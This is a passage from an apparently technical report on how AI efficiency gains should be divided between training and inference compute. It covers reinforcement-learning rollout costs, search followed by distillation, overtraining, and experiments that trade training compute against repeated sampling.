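However, neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The dataset gives a fairly clear total, but fits with a high estimate for one rate have a low estimate for the other. Anson Ho, who led the study, writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes assigned most of the gain to parameters instead. He still thinks better data accounts for most recent progress, partly because developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text and now spend billions of dollars on data.

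Better data can also act partly as a parameter gain, though. Carefully chosen text can help a small model do well on the tasks that text covers, as with Microsoft's Phi models, and a developer testing the model on those tasks would see a parameter gain. The formula describes loss on general text, so the split between data and parameter gains may be different on a benchmark.

Davidson and Houlden use the conversion to check an estimate of r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They start with 1.4, a figure for training efficiency in computer vision, and reduce it to about 1 to allow for smaller gains at inference. This reduction may be reasonable for vision, since Ho and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu which found that most progress there came from using compute better, rather than data. For language models, the reduction would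 be too small if most gains come from using data better.

After a pure data gain, a developer can still reduce inference compute by using the saved training compute to overtrain a smaller model. With an exchange rate c between 0.5 and 1, this would cut inference compute by a factor of 2 to 4, but training would then use as much compute as before.

### Inference inside training

Developers train models on a fixed body of text, but they now also run models to train them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each problem. A program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this takes a lot of inference because the model changes with every update and has to write new answers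 each time instead of reusing old ones.

The survey cites measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of each training step's time, with the highest figures for tasks with long answers. Studies of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model found somewhat lower shares. *SRT* (2026) gives an average of 65% across four training algorithms, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives at least 50%.

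The share of reinforcement learning time spent generating answers depends heavily on their length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes teaching two models to reason in Cantonese, one with 8 billion parameters and the other a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. In a short first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the main stage, where the models wrote long chains of reasoning, it took 81% and 87%. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384, and most of the time was spent waiting for them.

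Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers took 1,697 GPU-hours in this project (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), compared with 327 for all the team's other training. Generation was therefore about 70% of the total (calculated from these figures). The project started from existing models, so these figures exclude the original pre-training, which would have taken far more compute than the team used.

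Suppose that generation takes 70% of a training budget and inference becomes four times cheaper. The other 30% stays the same and the 70% falls to 17.5%, so training costs 47.5% of what it did. With s for generation's share of the budget, the new cost is (1 − s) + s/4:

| Share of training budget spent on generation | Training cost after inference becomes four times cheaper |
|---|---|
| 35% | 74% |
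| 50% | 63% |
| 70% | 48% |
| 90% | 33% |

The first row would apply to a developer that spends half its training budget on reinforcement learning and 70% of that half on generation. Even if inference were free, this developer's training costs would fall by only 35%. It might prefer to generate more answers for the same money, so it also faces the choice between a cheaper result and a better one during training.

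These are shares of time or money, and the shares of FLOP are different. By the rules of thumb, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so if each token is used in one update, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. If generation takes 70% of the time, the chips must be doing about one-seventh as many operations per second during generation as during the updates (calculated from these shares).

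*SortedRL* (2026) attributes this to memory. The model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips must load its parameters and its stored record of earlier text, so they spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning (1% to 10% in their appendix). An inference method that reduces FLOP but not memory traffic might therefore save little in reinforcement learning, while one that reduces memory traffic could save a lot.

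Reinforcement learning also changes the result of the fourfold gain. The table for that gain shows training costs falling to a quarter in every case, which is true if all training consists of reading text. Suppose instead that reinforcement learning is half the budget, and that its cost is proportional to the size of the model while the number of answers stays the same. Training an equally capable model would then cost 25% of the old amount with a parameter gain, 38% with a balanced gain and 63% with a data gain. The data gain saves the least because it leaves the model as large as before, so each answer costs the same. These figures would be too high if the new method also reduced the number of answers the model needs to learn from.

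Inference efficiency also affects the cost of training through synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and training on it takes 4.8 × 10²². If both cost the same per FLOP, cutting the cost of inference to a quarter would reduce the total cost by 56%. Writing the text takes more compute than training on it if the writer has more than three times as many parameters as the model being trained. Discarding some of the output further raises the ratio of writing compute to training compute.

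Distillation also requires inference, because the larger model must generate the outputs that the smaller one learns from. Denain and Wu count synthetic data generation as part of research and development rather than the final training run, so the cost of generating these outputs wouldn't appear in the training cost of a named model.

### Search followed by distillation

A developer can also use inference to make a model better. If a model gives better answers when it reasons for longer, the developer can run it that way, record the answers, and train a new model to produce them directly. The extra reasoning happens once, during training, and every later user gets some of the benefit without the new model repeating it.

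Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. Its neural network looked at a board and estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. The training went as follows:

1. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Each used a search that called the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies, so it played much better than the network could alone.
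2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and the results of the games.
3. The improved network then guided a new round of search, which played better still, and the process started again.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero with search had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol and taken months to train. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to zero. Progress stopped after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting its own search.

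| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

The network alone, without any search, eventually played at about the level of a professional, which is a lot of skill to transfer into a model that needs little compute to run. But the final program was still more than 2,000 points better with search, so distillation captured only part of what the search could do.

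Ord suggests that developers could do the same with language models. A developer would start with a model such as GPT-4o, have it reason at length as OpenAI's o1 does, and then train a new model to give the final answer without the intermediate steps. If this worked, the new model would be more capable than the old one without using more compute per answer, and the developer could repeat the process with the new model. Each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run.

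Ord says it is not at all clear whether this would work. The process could plateau after a few rounds, or each round could take too long. Each new model might also need many more parameters than the last to absorb what the longer reasoning had found, and the higher cost of inference would then offset some of the gain. If the number of parameters had to double each time, each token would cost 32 times as much after five rounds.

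Scoring answers is another difficulty. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so millions of games can provide reliable training data without further checking. Developers can check many proofs and programs in a similar way. It is harder to judge an essay or a business plan, and a model trained on answers that only seemed good would learn to repeat their mistakes. Ord thinks developers could still make progress by generating many essays, editing them over several rounds and keeping the best, but the quality of the result depends on the judge.

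Longer thinking also has to produce better answers, or the developer has no improvement to distil. Ord observed in early 2025 that many methods for using extra inference reached a point beyond which more compute made no difference.

A less ambitious version is to add the best output to the next model's training text, without repeating the cycle. This would help a developer that is running out of good text. The web contains about 30 times as many tokens as a model like GPT-4 needs, but Ord cites court documents in which Meta's Llama 3 team called a library of pirated books essential for matching the best models. In the Chinchilla example, a developer that uses a parameter gain to build a better model needs 2.8 trillion tokens, twice as many as before. If it can't find enough text, it may have to use some of its inference compute to generate the rest, or use more of the gain to make the model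 cheaper instead of better.

### Gains that help only one side

Several techniques make a finished model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train:

- Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer digits, so the chips have less data to move.
- Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Villalobos and Atkinson give it as an example of accepting somewhat lower performance in exchange for cheaper inference.
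- Caching keeps the results of processing earlier text, which saves a great deal for AI agents that read the same documents again and again.
- Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all of them in one pass, which takes much less time than writing them one by one.

A developer can also send easy questions to a smaller model. Because of gains like these, Davidson and Houlden raise their estimate of r for inference alone from about 1 to between 1 and 2. They don't measure the individual techniques, so the increase is a judgement.

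Speculative decoding saves time because the large model can check several guessed tokens together while loading its parameters only once. The total FLOP usually goes up slightly, since the model has to process every guess, including the wrong ones. The gain would therefore show up in prices but not in inference efficiency measured in FLOP.

Training gets less from such techniques. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that the share of peak chip speed that large training runs achieve varied by less than a factor of two over six years, and that many optimisations apply only to inference. A single comment is weak evidence, but the difference has a plausible explanation. In training, chips process whole texts at once and spend less time waiting for memory, so these methods have less waste to remove.

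The division isn't strict, however. Developers can use lower precision in training too. By the figures Denain and Wu use, the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip is about 50% higher with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit, and the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2 model at the lower precision. Any method that speeds up generation can also help reinforcement learning, though a developer may have to adapt it first.

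For example, *NgramRL* (2026) explains that existing versions of speculative decoding assume that the large model stays the same, but reinforcement learning changes it at every step, so a small model that guessed well at the start may guess badly later. The data needed for training also leaves little room in the chips' memory for a second model. Copying phrases from the prompt needs no second model, but it rarely works for long chains of reasoning, because they share little text with the question.

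Reinforcement learning has one advantage here because the same problems come up repeatedly. *SRT* reports that a model's answers to a question are often very similar from one round of training to the next, and uses the earlier answers as guesses for the new ones. This applies an inference technique to reduce the cost of training.

Other gains come only in training. An optimiser is the procedure that sets how much to change each parameter after an error. A better one reduces the amount of training needed, but it isn't used once the model is finished. Ho and colleagues describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits with a modern optimiser, loss function and methods to prevent overfitting. These changes reduced its error rate by 60%. Because he kept the network the same size, reading each digit took about as much compute as before.

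Better methods of sharing work among thousands of chips also reduce the cost of a training run without changing the finished model. An optimiser that reaches the same loss with a quarter of the tokens is a data gain in the formula. A developer that used it to match its old model would save three-quarters of the training compute, but would save nothing at inference unless it put some of the saving into overtraining. If it kept its training budget the same and built the compute-optimal model, that model would be better but would take about twice as much compute per token to run.

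## Theory of the best split between training and inference

A developer can already reach the same performance with less inference compute by overtraining a model, or with less training compute by letting a model make many attempts at each problem. The rate at which one kind of compute can replace the other largely determines the best split of a budget, and therefore the best use of an efficiency gain.

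### Techniques that exchange one kind of compute for the other

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) surveyed techniques that move compute between training and inference while holding performance constant. They estimated the span of each technique, or how far a developer can push it before the exchange rate becomes worse than 6 to 1. The last column of the table divides the inference span by the training span to get an average value of c, the OOMs of inference compute saved per extra OOM of training compute.

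| Technique | Span in training | Span in inference | Average c (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 0.6 |
| Tree search in board games | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | 1 |
| Pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check answers | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 2 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive to check answers | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 1.45 |

They gave no figures for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Developers at the time either used it or didn't, so there was no gradual increase to measure.

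Pruning counts here as a trade between training and inference compute because the version studied requires extra training. The developer removes the smallest 20% of the parameters, trains the network again, and repeats. Shrinking the network to a tenth of its original size this way takes about 4.5 times as much training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs of different sizes on the board game Hex and found that the trade-off between training and search depended on how well the program already played. For weak players, one OOM of training could replace about 1.6 OOMs of search. Near perfect play, 1.6 OOMs of training could replace only 1.1 OOMs of search, and at perfect play there was no trade-off left.

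Repeated sampling has by far the largest span when a computer can check every answer, as with programs that must pass tests. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated this span at 6 OOMs, but they extrapolated to twice the range of their data and had low confidence in the figure. On a set of mathematics problems, extra samples eventually stopped helping. The span is much smaller if the developer can submit only ten answers and must choose them without knowing which are right.

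Their rule of thumb is that each technique saves about 1 OOM of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. So c is a little below 1 when a developer adds training to save inference, and a little above 1 when it cuts training and makes up for it at inference.

Developers can combine techniques that work in different ways. In Hex, the combined span of overtraining and search was nearly the sum of their separate spans. Overtraining and pruning probably don't combine well, since both work by making the model smaller. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, except where answers are easy to check.

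Developers have already used some of this room. In 2023, most language models were neither overtrained nor given much compute per answer. Overtraining and spending more compute per answer have since become common, according to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

### The share of compute that should go to training

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil used the exchange rate to work out how much a developer should spend on each. Let T be the training compute and I the total inference compute over the model's lifetime. Suppose the developer increases T by 1%. This costs 0.01 × T. At equal performance, it also reduces I by about c%, which saves 0.01 × c × I. If cI is larger than T, the extra training more than pays for itself. If cI is smaller than T, the developer would do better to train less. Total compute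 is therefore lowest when T = cI, which gives:

training share = c / (1 + c)

inference share = 1 / (1 + c)

When c = 1, the best split gives training and inference equal shares. A developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference could use 10 for each instead. Users would get the same performance, and the total would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

Erdil's other example has c = 2 and a budget of 300 zettaFLOP. An equal split allocates 150 each to training and inference. If the developer then increases training by 0.1 OOM, it can reduce inference by 0.2 OOM, and the total falls to about 283. The rule allocates 200 to training and 100 to inference. From that split, the same change would raise the total to about 315, and the opposite change would also raise it.

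A developer who assumes c = 1 when it is really 2 would do at worst about as badly as the equal split in this example, which uses only about 6% more compute than necessary. Small errors in c therefore waste little compute. The best amounts of training and inference compute would differ by a factor of ten only if c were above 10 or below 0.1, and no technique in the survey comes near either value. Erdil concludes that developers should spend similar amounts of compute on both.

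The rule gives a range of splits if c depends on the direction of the change. Suppose c is 0.5 when adding training saves inference, but 2 when cutting training requires more inference. By the same rule, no small change then saves compute as long as training takes between one-third and two-thirds of the total.

### How the exchange rate changes with overtraining

The rule depends only on the value of c near the developer's current choice, but c can change a lot as the developer moves away from that choice. The loss formula can be used to calculate how c changes with overtraining. The table below is an original calculation that sets both exponents in the formula to 0.3, close to the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, and treats Chinchilla as exactly compute-optimal. Each row describes a model smaller than Chinchilla, trained on enough extra text to reach the same loss.

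| Size relative to Chinchilla | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | c at this point | Best training share | Lifetime tokens for which this size is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.2× | 1.7 | 62% | 6 trillion |
| 1/3 | 1.7× | 0.8 | 44% | 28 trillion |
| 1/4 | 2.8× | 0.5 | 32% | 100 trillion |
| 1/5 | 5.1× | 0.3 | 23% | 350 trillion |

At the compute-optimal point, making the model slightly smaller and training it on slightly more text barely changes training compute, so c is unlimited there. A developer that expects to run its model at all should therefore overtrain it a little.

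Further reductions soon require much more training compute. In this calculation, no amount of text could make up for cutting the model to less than about a tenth of its size. Overtraining until c falls to one-sixth, the limit in the survey, saves about 0.8 OOM of inference compute but adds 1.2 OOM of training compute, close to the survey's own figures.

Between the top and bottom rows, lifetime use grows almost 60-fold, while the best training share falls from 62% to 23%. Training and inference should therefore get roughly equal compute over a wide range of use, but inference gradually takes a larger share as developers run out of efficient ways to shrink the model. Erdil considers this the most plausible way his conclusion could be wrong, although he adds that developers might discover new techniques that extend the range.

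Villalobos and Atkinson imagine a service with 300 million users, each sending one 1,000-token query a day. It would handle about 110 trillion tokens a year. According to the table, a developer who plans to run the service for a year with a model as good as Chinchilla should make the model about a quarter of Chinchilla's size.

### Why doubling all compute more than doubles output

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use the same exchange rate in the Epoch AI essay on training a model once and running many copies. They write output as a function f(T, I) of training and inference compute and make two assumptions:

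1. With the same trained model, twice the inference compute gives twice the output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. Output is therefore g(T) × I, where g(T) depends only on training.
2. Dividing training compute by any factor x and multiplying inference compute by x^c leaves output unchanged. This is the exchange rate again, here assumed to hold at every scale.

Since x can be any factor, set it equal to T. Training compute becomes 1 and inference compute becomes I × T^c, so f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the assumption about copies, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. As g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to:

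I × T^c

If a developer doubles both training and inference compute, the extra copies multiply output by 2 and the better model multiplies it by 2^c, for a total factor of 2^(1+c). This is about 2.8 for c = 1/2, 4 for c = 1 and 8 for c = 2. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu show that in a simple economy where AI systems manufacture the chips they run on, these returns would make growth accelerate.

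This result doesn't require the exchange to hold at every scale. A developer that doubles both training and inference compute keeps the ratio between them the same, so the exchange only has to work within some range of ratios. But the returns can't continue forever, because each doubling reduces the compute needed per unit of output, and Erdil and Besiroglu observe that no system could write an original token with less than about 1 FLOP. For any given task, more training must eventually stop improving the model's performance.

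The formula also gives the split that produces the most output from a fixed amount of compute. Increasing T by 1% raises output by c%, while increasing I by 1% raises it by 1%, so the last unit of compute adds the same output whether it goes to training or inference when T = cI. The same split minimises the compute needed for a given output.

### Comparing uses of a fourfold gain

The calculations in this subsection are original and combine the production function with a gain in training efficiency.

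If training becomes four times as efficient, T units of physical compute give an effective compute of 4T. Output becomes proportional to I × (4T)^c, which is 4^c times what it was. This factor is the same however the developer divides its compute, so the best share of physical compute to use for training is still c/(1 + c), though that share now produces a better model.

Alternatively, the developer could hold capability fixed by training an equally good model with T/4 and moving the other 3T/4 to inference. At the best initial split, T equals cI, so inference compute and output both grow by a factor of 1 + 0.75c.

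A developer that doesn't need more output can use the gain to cut costs. Reducing training and inference compute by the same proportion saves more than rebuilding the same model with a quarter of the training compute. With c = 1, the developer would halve both. Effective training compute would still double, and the better model would do the same work with half the inference compute.

| c | Output, better model | Output, same model and more copies | Total compute for the old output, better model | Total compute for the old output, same model |
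|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2× | about 1.4× | 63% | 75% |
| 1 | 4× | 1.75× | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 16× | 2.5× | 40% | 50% |

The better model has the advantage in every row, though the advantage is large when c is 2 and modest when c is 1/2. Experiments on coding and mathematics give different values of c for different tasks.

Moving compute to inference helps less than training a better model because it can add only as many copies as training's share of the compute could run. With c = 1, training takes half the compute, so even if training took no compute, inference compute would only double. The formula sets no such limit on the gains from a better model.

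If the fourfold gain is a parameter gain, the lower compute per token multiplies both output columns by another four, so their ratio stays the same.

This theory treats one copy of a very capable model as equivalent to some number of copies of a weaker one. That may be wrong for research, because many researchers working at once get in each other's way, and some problems are beyond a weaker model however many copies work on them.

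### When the task is already done well enough

Training a better model has no advantage if customers have no use for the extra capability. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer messages into categories, and the model already makes as few mistakes as the company's best staff. The company splits its compute equally between training and inference, and training then becomes four times as efficient. If the company trains a better model, it will sort no more messages than before. If it rebuilds the same model and moves the saved compute to inference, it can sort 1.75 times as many.

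This company would benefit even more from better inference methods. A fourfold gain in inference efficiency would let it sort four times as many messages without new training.

In an intermediate case, a better model might help with c = 1 until effective compute has doubled, and then stop helping. The company should then keep half its training compute in training, which is enough to double effective compute, and move the other half to inference. Output would triple, compared with doubling if the company kept all the compute in training (calculated from the production function).

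*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, includes this kind of limit. Each task has an amount of effective training compute at which a model can do it with the minimum inference compute. A model with less training can still do the task, but it needs m OOMs more inference compute for each OOM of missing training compute, so m plays the role of c. The default value of m is 2, with a range from 1 to 4. Inference compute can rise to at most 100,000 times the minimum by default, with a range from 1,000 to 10 million. At the defaults, inference can therefore make up for at most a 316-fold shortfall in training compute.

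The table shows how quadrupling effective training compute affects four tasks, based on *GATE*'s equations and default values. Inference compute is shown relative to each task's minimum.

| Training the task needs, relative to the current model's | Running cost now | Running cost after the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same or less | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 100 | 6.25 |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 625 |
| 1,000 times | impossible | 62,500 |

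The better model doesn't help with the easiest tasks. For the two in the middle, it reduces the running cost 16-fold, which agrees with the production function for c = 2. It also makes the hardest task possible, though at a cost that few customers would pay. The value of a training gain therefore depends on how much demand is for tasks that current models can already do cheaply. The minimum running cost in *GATE* already assumes as much overtraining as possible, so more training can't reduce it.

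However, *GATE* can't show which kind of efficiency a developer should work on, because in its model every software improvement makes training and inference compute more productive by the same factor. The paper lists this as a limitation, since some methods reduce the compute needed for tasks AI can already do, while others make new tasks possible.

### Uncertain demand, timing and memory

A developer pays for training before it knows how much people will use the model. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) compares two models by dividing the extra compute used to train one by the compute it saves on each token. The result is the number of tokens the developer must serve before the savings equal the extra training compute. The quarter-sized model in the overtraining table takes 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP more to train than Chinchilla and saves 1.05 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so it breaks even after about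 10 trillion tokens, which would take about 100 days at 100 billion tokens a day.

If the developer cares only about average cost, and the cost per token doesn't change with demand, it only needs to know the average demand. Suppose the model is equally likely to handle 2 trillion or 30 trillion tokens. The average is 16 trillion, so the smaller model is the better choice, even though there is a 50% chance that its extra training will cost more than it saves. A developer with little cash might reasonably choose the larger model to avoid that risk.

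Inference spending is easier to adjust than training spending because the developer can buy more when customers arrive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that extra inference compute improves only the current answer, but a developer can save it for hard or valuable questions. Training compute improves every answer, including many that were already good enough. The flexibility of inference spending is a reason to train somewhat less than the rule recommends when demand is very uncertain.

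Inference also happens later than training, when compute is cheaper, which Erdil mentions as a reason developers might use more compute for inference. The effect is fairly small. The rule for the best shares applies to money as well as to FLOP, so with c = 1 the developer should spend equal amounts on training and inference. If hardware costs fall by 30% between training and the average moment of use, the same money buys about 1.4 times as much compute for inference (calculated from the rule).

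Memory has the opposite effect because it slows chips more in inference than in training. If a FLOP takes three times as much chip time in inference as in training, equal spending buys three times as many FLOP for training as for inference, though the shares of chip time are still equal. A developer applying the rule should therefore count chip-hours or money rather than FLOP.

### How training changes the value of extra attempts

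The production function assumes that the exchange rate stays the same however well trained the model is. For repeated attempts, theory suggests that the rate changes with training. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a theoretical model simple enough to solve exactly, in which some questions are much harder than others and a perfect checker recognises any correct answer.

In this model, the share of questions still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−h), so extra attempts help more when h is larger. Cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts if h is 0.5, and 100,000 times as many if h is 0.2.

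Training raises h up to a limit set by the task. After many attempts, most of the remaining failures are on questions where each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. A poorly trained model has many such questions, including some that aren't especially difficult. As training reduces the model's errors, it can solve these easier questions within a reasonable number of attempts. h reaches its limit when only the inherently hard questions are left.

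Under the rule Levi derives for dividing a budget, a developer trains until h is close to its limit and then puts further compute into attempts. Before that point, training both reduces errors directly and makes each later attempt more useful. A developer that treats h as constant ignores the second benefit and will train too little.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a different simple model, in which an imperfect scorer chooses among the answers. If the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, more attempts are a better use of compute than more training data, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This fits Levi's result, since the model still has much to learn on a hard task.

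Levi tested the prediction in simulations and two small experiments. One experiment retrained the last layer of an image classifier and measured difficulty by how much human labellers disagreed. The other trained a small language model on a larger model's answers to school mathematics problems, using between 10 and 6,309 examples. In both experiments, h rose with more training data and then levelled off.

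The models in these tests are very different from frontier language models. The theory covers only the training of a final linear layer, and the random variation is in the correct answer rather than in the model's attempts, although Levi argues that this doesn't affect the exponent. Levi only conjectures that large language models follow the same pattern. A more capable model might also make the task easier, in which case the limit on h would keep rising and the developer might never reach the point where it should stop training.

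If the pattern does hold, the best use of an efficiency gain depends on whether h is still rising. While it is, the developer should use the gain to train a better model. Once h has levelled off at, say, 0.5, cutting the compute per attempt to a quarter would allow four times as many attempts and halve the failures. A developer planning for many attempts might also choose a different model from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports that the best model size and number of training tokens change when the developer takes into account how much compute it will use for sampling.

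## Experiments that trade training compute for inference compute

Researchers can measure the exchange rate c by training models with different amounts of compute and varying how much each one uses at inference.

### Search in a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a close relative of AlphaGo Zero, to train about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and played them against each other in about 700 million games.

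On the 9 × 9 board, Jones varied the number of positions each program searched per move from 1 to 512. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search, so c was about 1.2 (the base-10 logarithm of 15). For example, it could search about 4 positions per move and match a program that searched 64.

Jones was surprised that training compute and inference compute were so easy to exchange, having expected compute to go much further at inference. The suggested reason for that expectation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

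The exchange stops once the search is down to a single position, because there is no more search to remove. Each program's rating also levelled off as its search grew. The figure of 15 is an average over weak and strong players, and Villalobos and Atkinson's values for Hex lie on either side of it, at about 1.6 for weak players and 0.7 near perfect play.

### Scaling laws that count inference demand

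In language models, the simplest way to trade training for inference is to overtrain. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss they wanted and looked for the model that reaches it with the least total compute over its lifetime:

6 × N × D + 2 × N × (lifetime inference tokens)

"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" uses Hoffmann's constants to find numerically the model size and amount of training text that minimize total compute. Suppose a developer wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects to process 10 trillion tokens at inference. Training a model with 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text as the larger model reduces total compute by 28%. Training compute rises by 29% and inference compute falls by 55%, so c averages about 3 over this step (calculated from the sizes and token counts). When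 demand is much lower than the number of training tokens, the compute-optimal model comes close to minimizing total compute.

These results rely on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted almost entirely to runs with fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and on up to 10,000 for the smallest model. The loss and the error rate on a broad set of language tests kept falling across the whole range, although each further improvement took much more text than the last.

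Extra text helped less than ordinary scaling laws predict. When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of longer training. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens per parameter, the fit to the shorter runs gives a c of about 3 or more, while the fit to all the runs gives 0.3 to 0.6. (This is an original calculation from the published constants, and the ranges allow for rounding.) A developer who relied on the shorter runs would therefore overtrain far too much. The lower range agrees with the overtraining table in the theory section, where the quarter-sized model has about 900 tokens per parameter and a c of 0.5.

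The researcher Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match the compute-optimal model, however much text it is trained on. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence of such a limit, since the loss in their experiments never stopped falling. But this doesn't rule the limit out, because a small model's loss can keep falling forever without reaching that of a larger model.

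They also repeated the calculation in money, assuming that chips run at 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. For a model of Chinchilla's quality that handles 2 trillion tokens, the standard design uses 1.3% more FLOP than the best one but costs 36% more. Because chips run so far below their peak speed when generating text, overtraining is worthwhile at much lower demand than a count of FLOP suggests.

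### Extra inference against a larger model

Overtraining reduces the compute needed for each answer. A developer can instead train a smaller model and use more compute on each question. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2.

The model used extra inference compute in two ways. In one, a version fine-tuned to correct mistakes revised its answer several times in a row. In the other, the model explored many possible solutions while a second model, called a process reward model, scored each step to guide the search towards promising ones.

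The best method depended on how hard the problem was for the model. Snell and colleagues measured difficulty by drawing 2,048 answers to each problem and sorting the problems into five groups by how often the model succeeded. On easier problems, where the first attempt was usually on the right track, revising tended to work best. On harder ones, trying several different approaches was often better. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of drawing many answers and keeping the best-scored one, using about a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty.

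They then compared the smaller model with one about 14 times as large, which answered each question once. Both had the same total compute for training and inference, and both were assumed to be trained on the same number of tokens. If the larger model handles as many tokens at inference as in training, it uses 14 × (6 + 2) = 112 units of compute. The smaller model uses 6 units for training, which leaves 106 for inference. Answering each question once would take 2 units, so it can use 53 times as many tokens per question.

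The next table extends this calculation to other, illustrative levels of demand. It is an original derivation. The last column gives the value of c at which the two models would be equally good.

| Inference tokens per training token | Tokens the smaller model can use for each one from the larger | c at which the models tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 404 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 53 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.1 |

The value of c must be below the one in the table if the smaller model wins and above it if the larger one wins. Snell and colleagues found that the smaller model often did better when inference was small compared with training, even on some hard questions. As inference grew, the smaller model kept its advantage on easy questions but lost it on harder ones. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little at any level, and only more training substantially improved results. So c is low for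 questions a model can nearly answer already, but for questions far beyond it, no practical amount of extra inference can replace training.

The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of extra training compute, because all of it goes into making the model larger. By Hoffmann's rule, a model with fewer parameters trained on more text would do better with the same compute.

Later work has found larger effects on similar problems. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model, helped by a process reward model, beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length. The best method again varied with the difficulty of the problem, and also with the model and reward model used.

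These results don't give a value for c, because the ratio of two models' parameter counts can differ from the ratio of their training compute. Developers often overtrain small models or distil them from large ones, so a model with 1 billion parameters may have taken far more than 1/405 of the compute used to train one with 405 billion. But the results do show that on mathematics, a small model can often find a correct solution, just not reliably on the first attempt.

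### Choosing the model and the number of attempts together

Snell and colleagues used fixed models, while Sardana and colleagues chose the model but assumed that it would answer each question once. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts at a question for the same compute. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Nicholas Roberts and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford worked out which model is best for repeated sampling.

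They added a term for the number of attempts, k, to Hoffmann's formula:

L = E + A / N^u + B / D^v + G / k^w

Here L measures how far the model is from certain success within k attempts (the average negative logarithm of pass@k), and the constants G and w describe how quickly further attempts help. The developer has one budget for training and another for answering a question:

6 × N × D ≤ training budget

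2 × N × k ≤ inference budget

When the training and inference budgets are both fixed, a larger model trains on fewer tokens and makes fewer attempts at inference. Hoffmann's rule balances only the effects of model size and the amount of training text, so accounting for the lost attempts always shifts the best choice towards a smaller model trained for longer.

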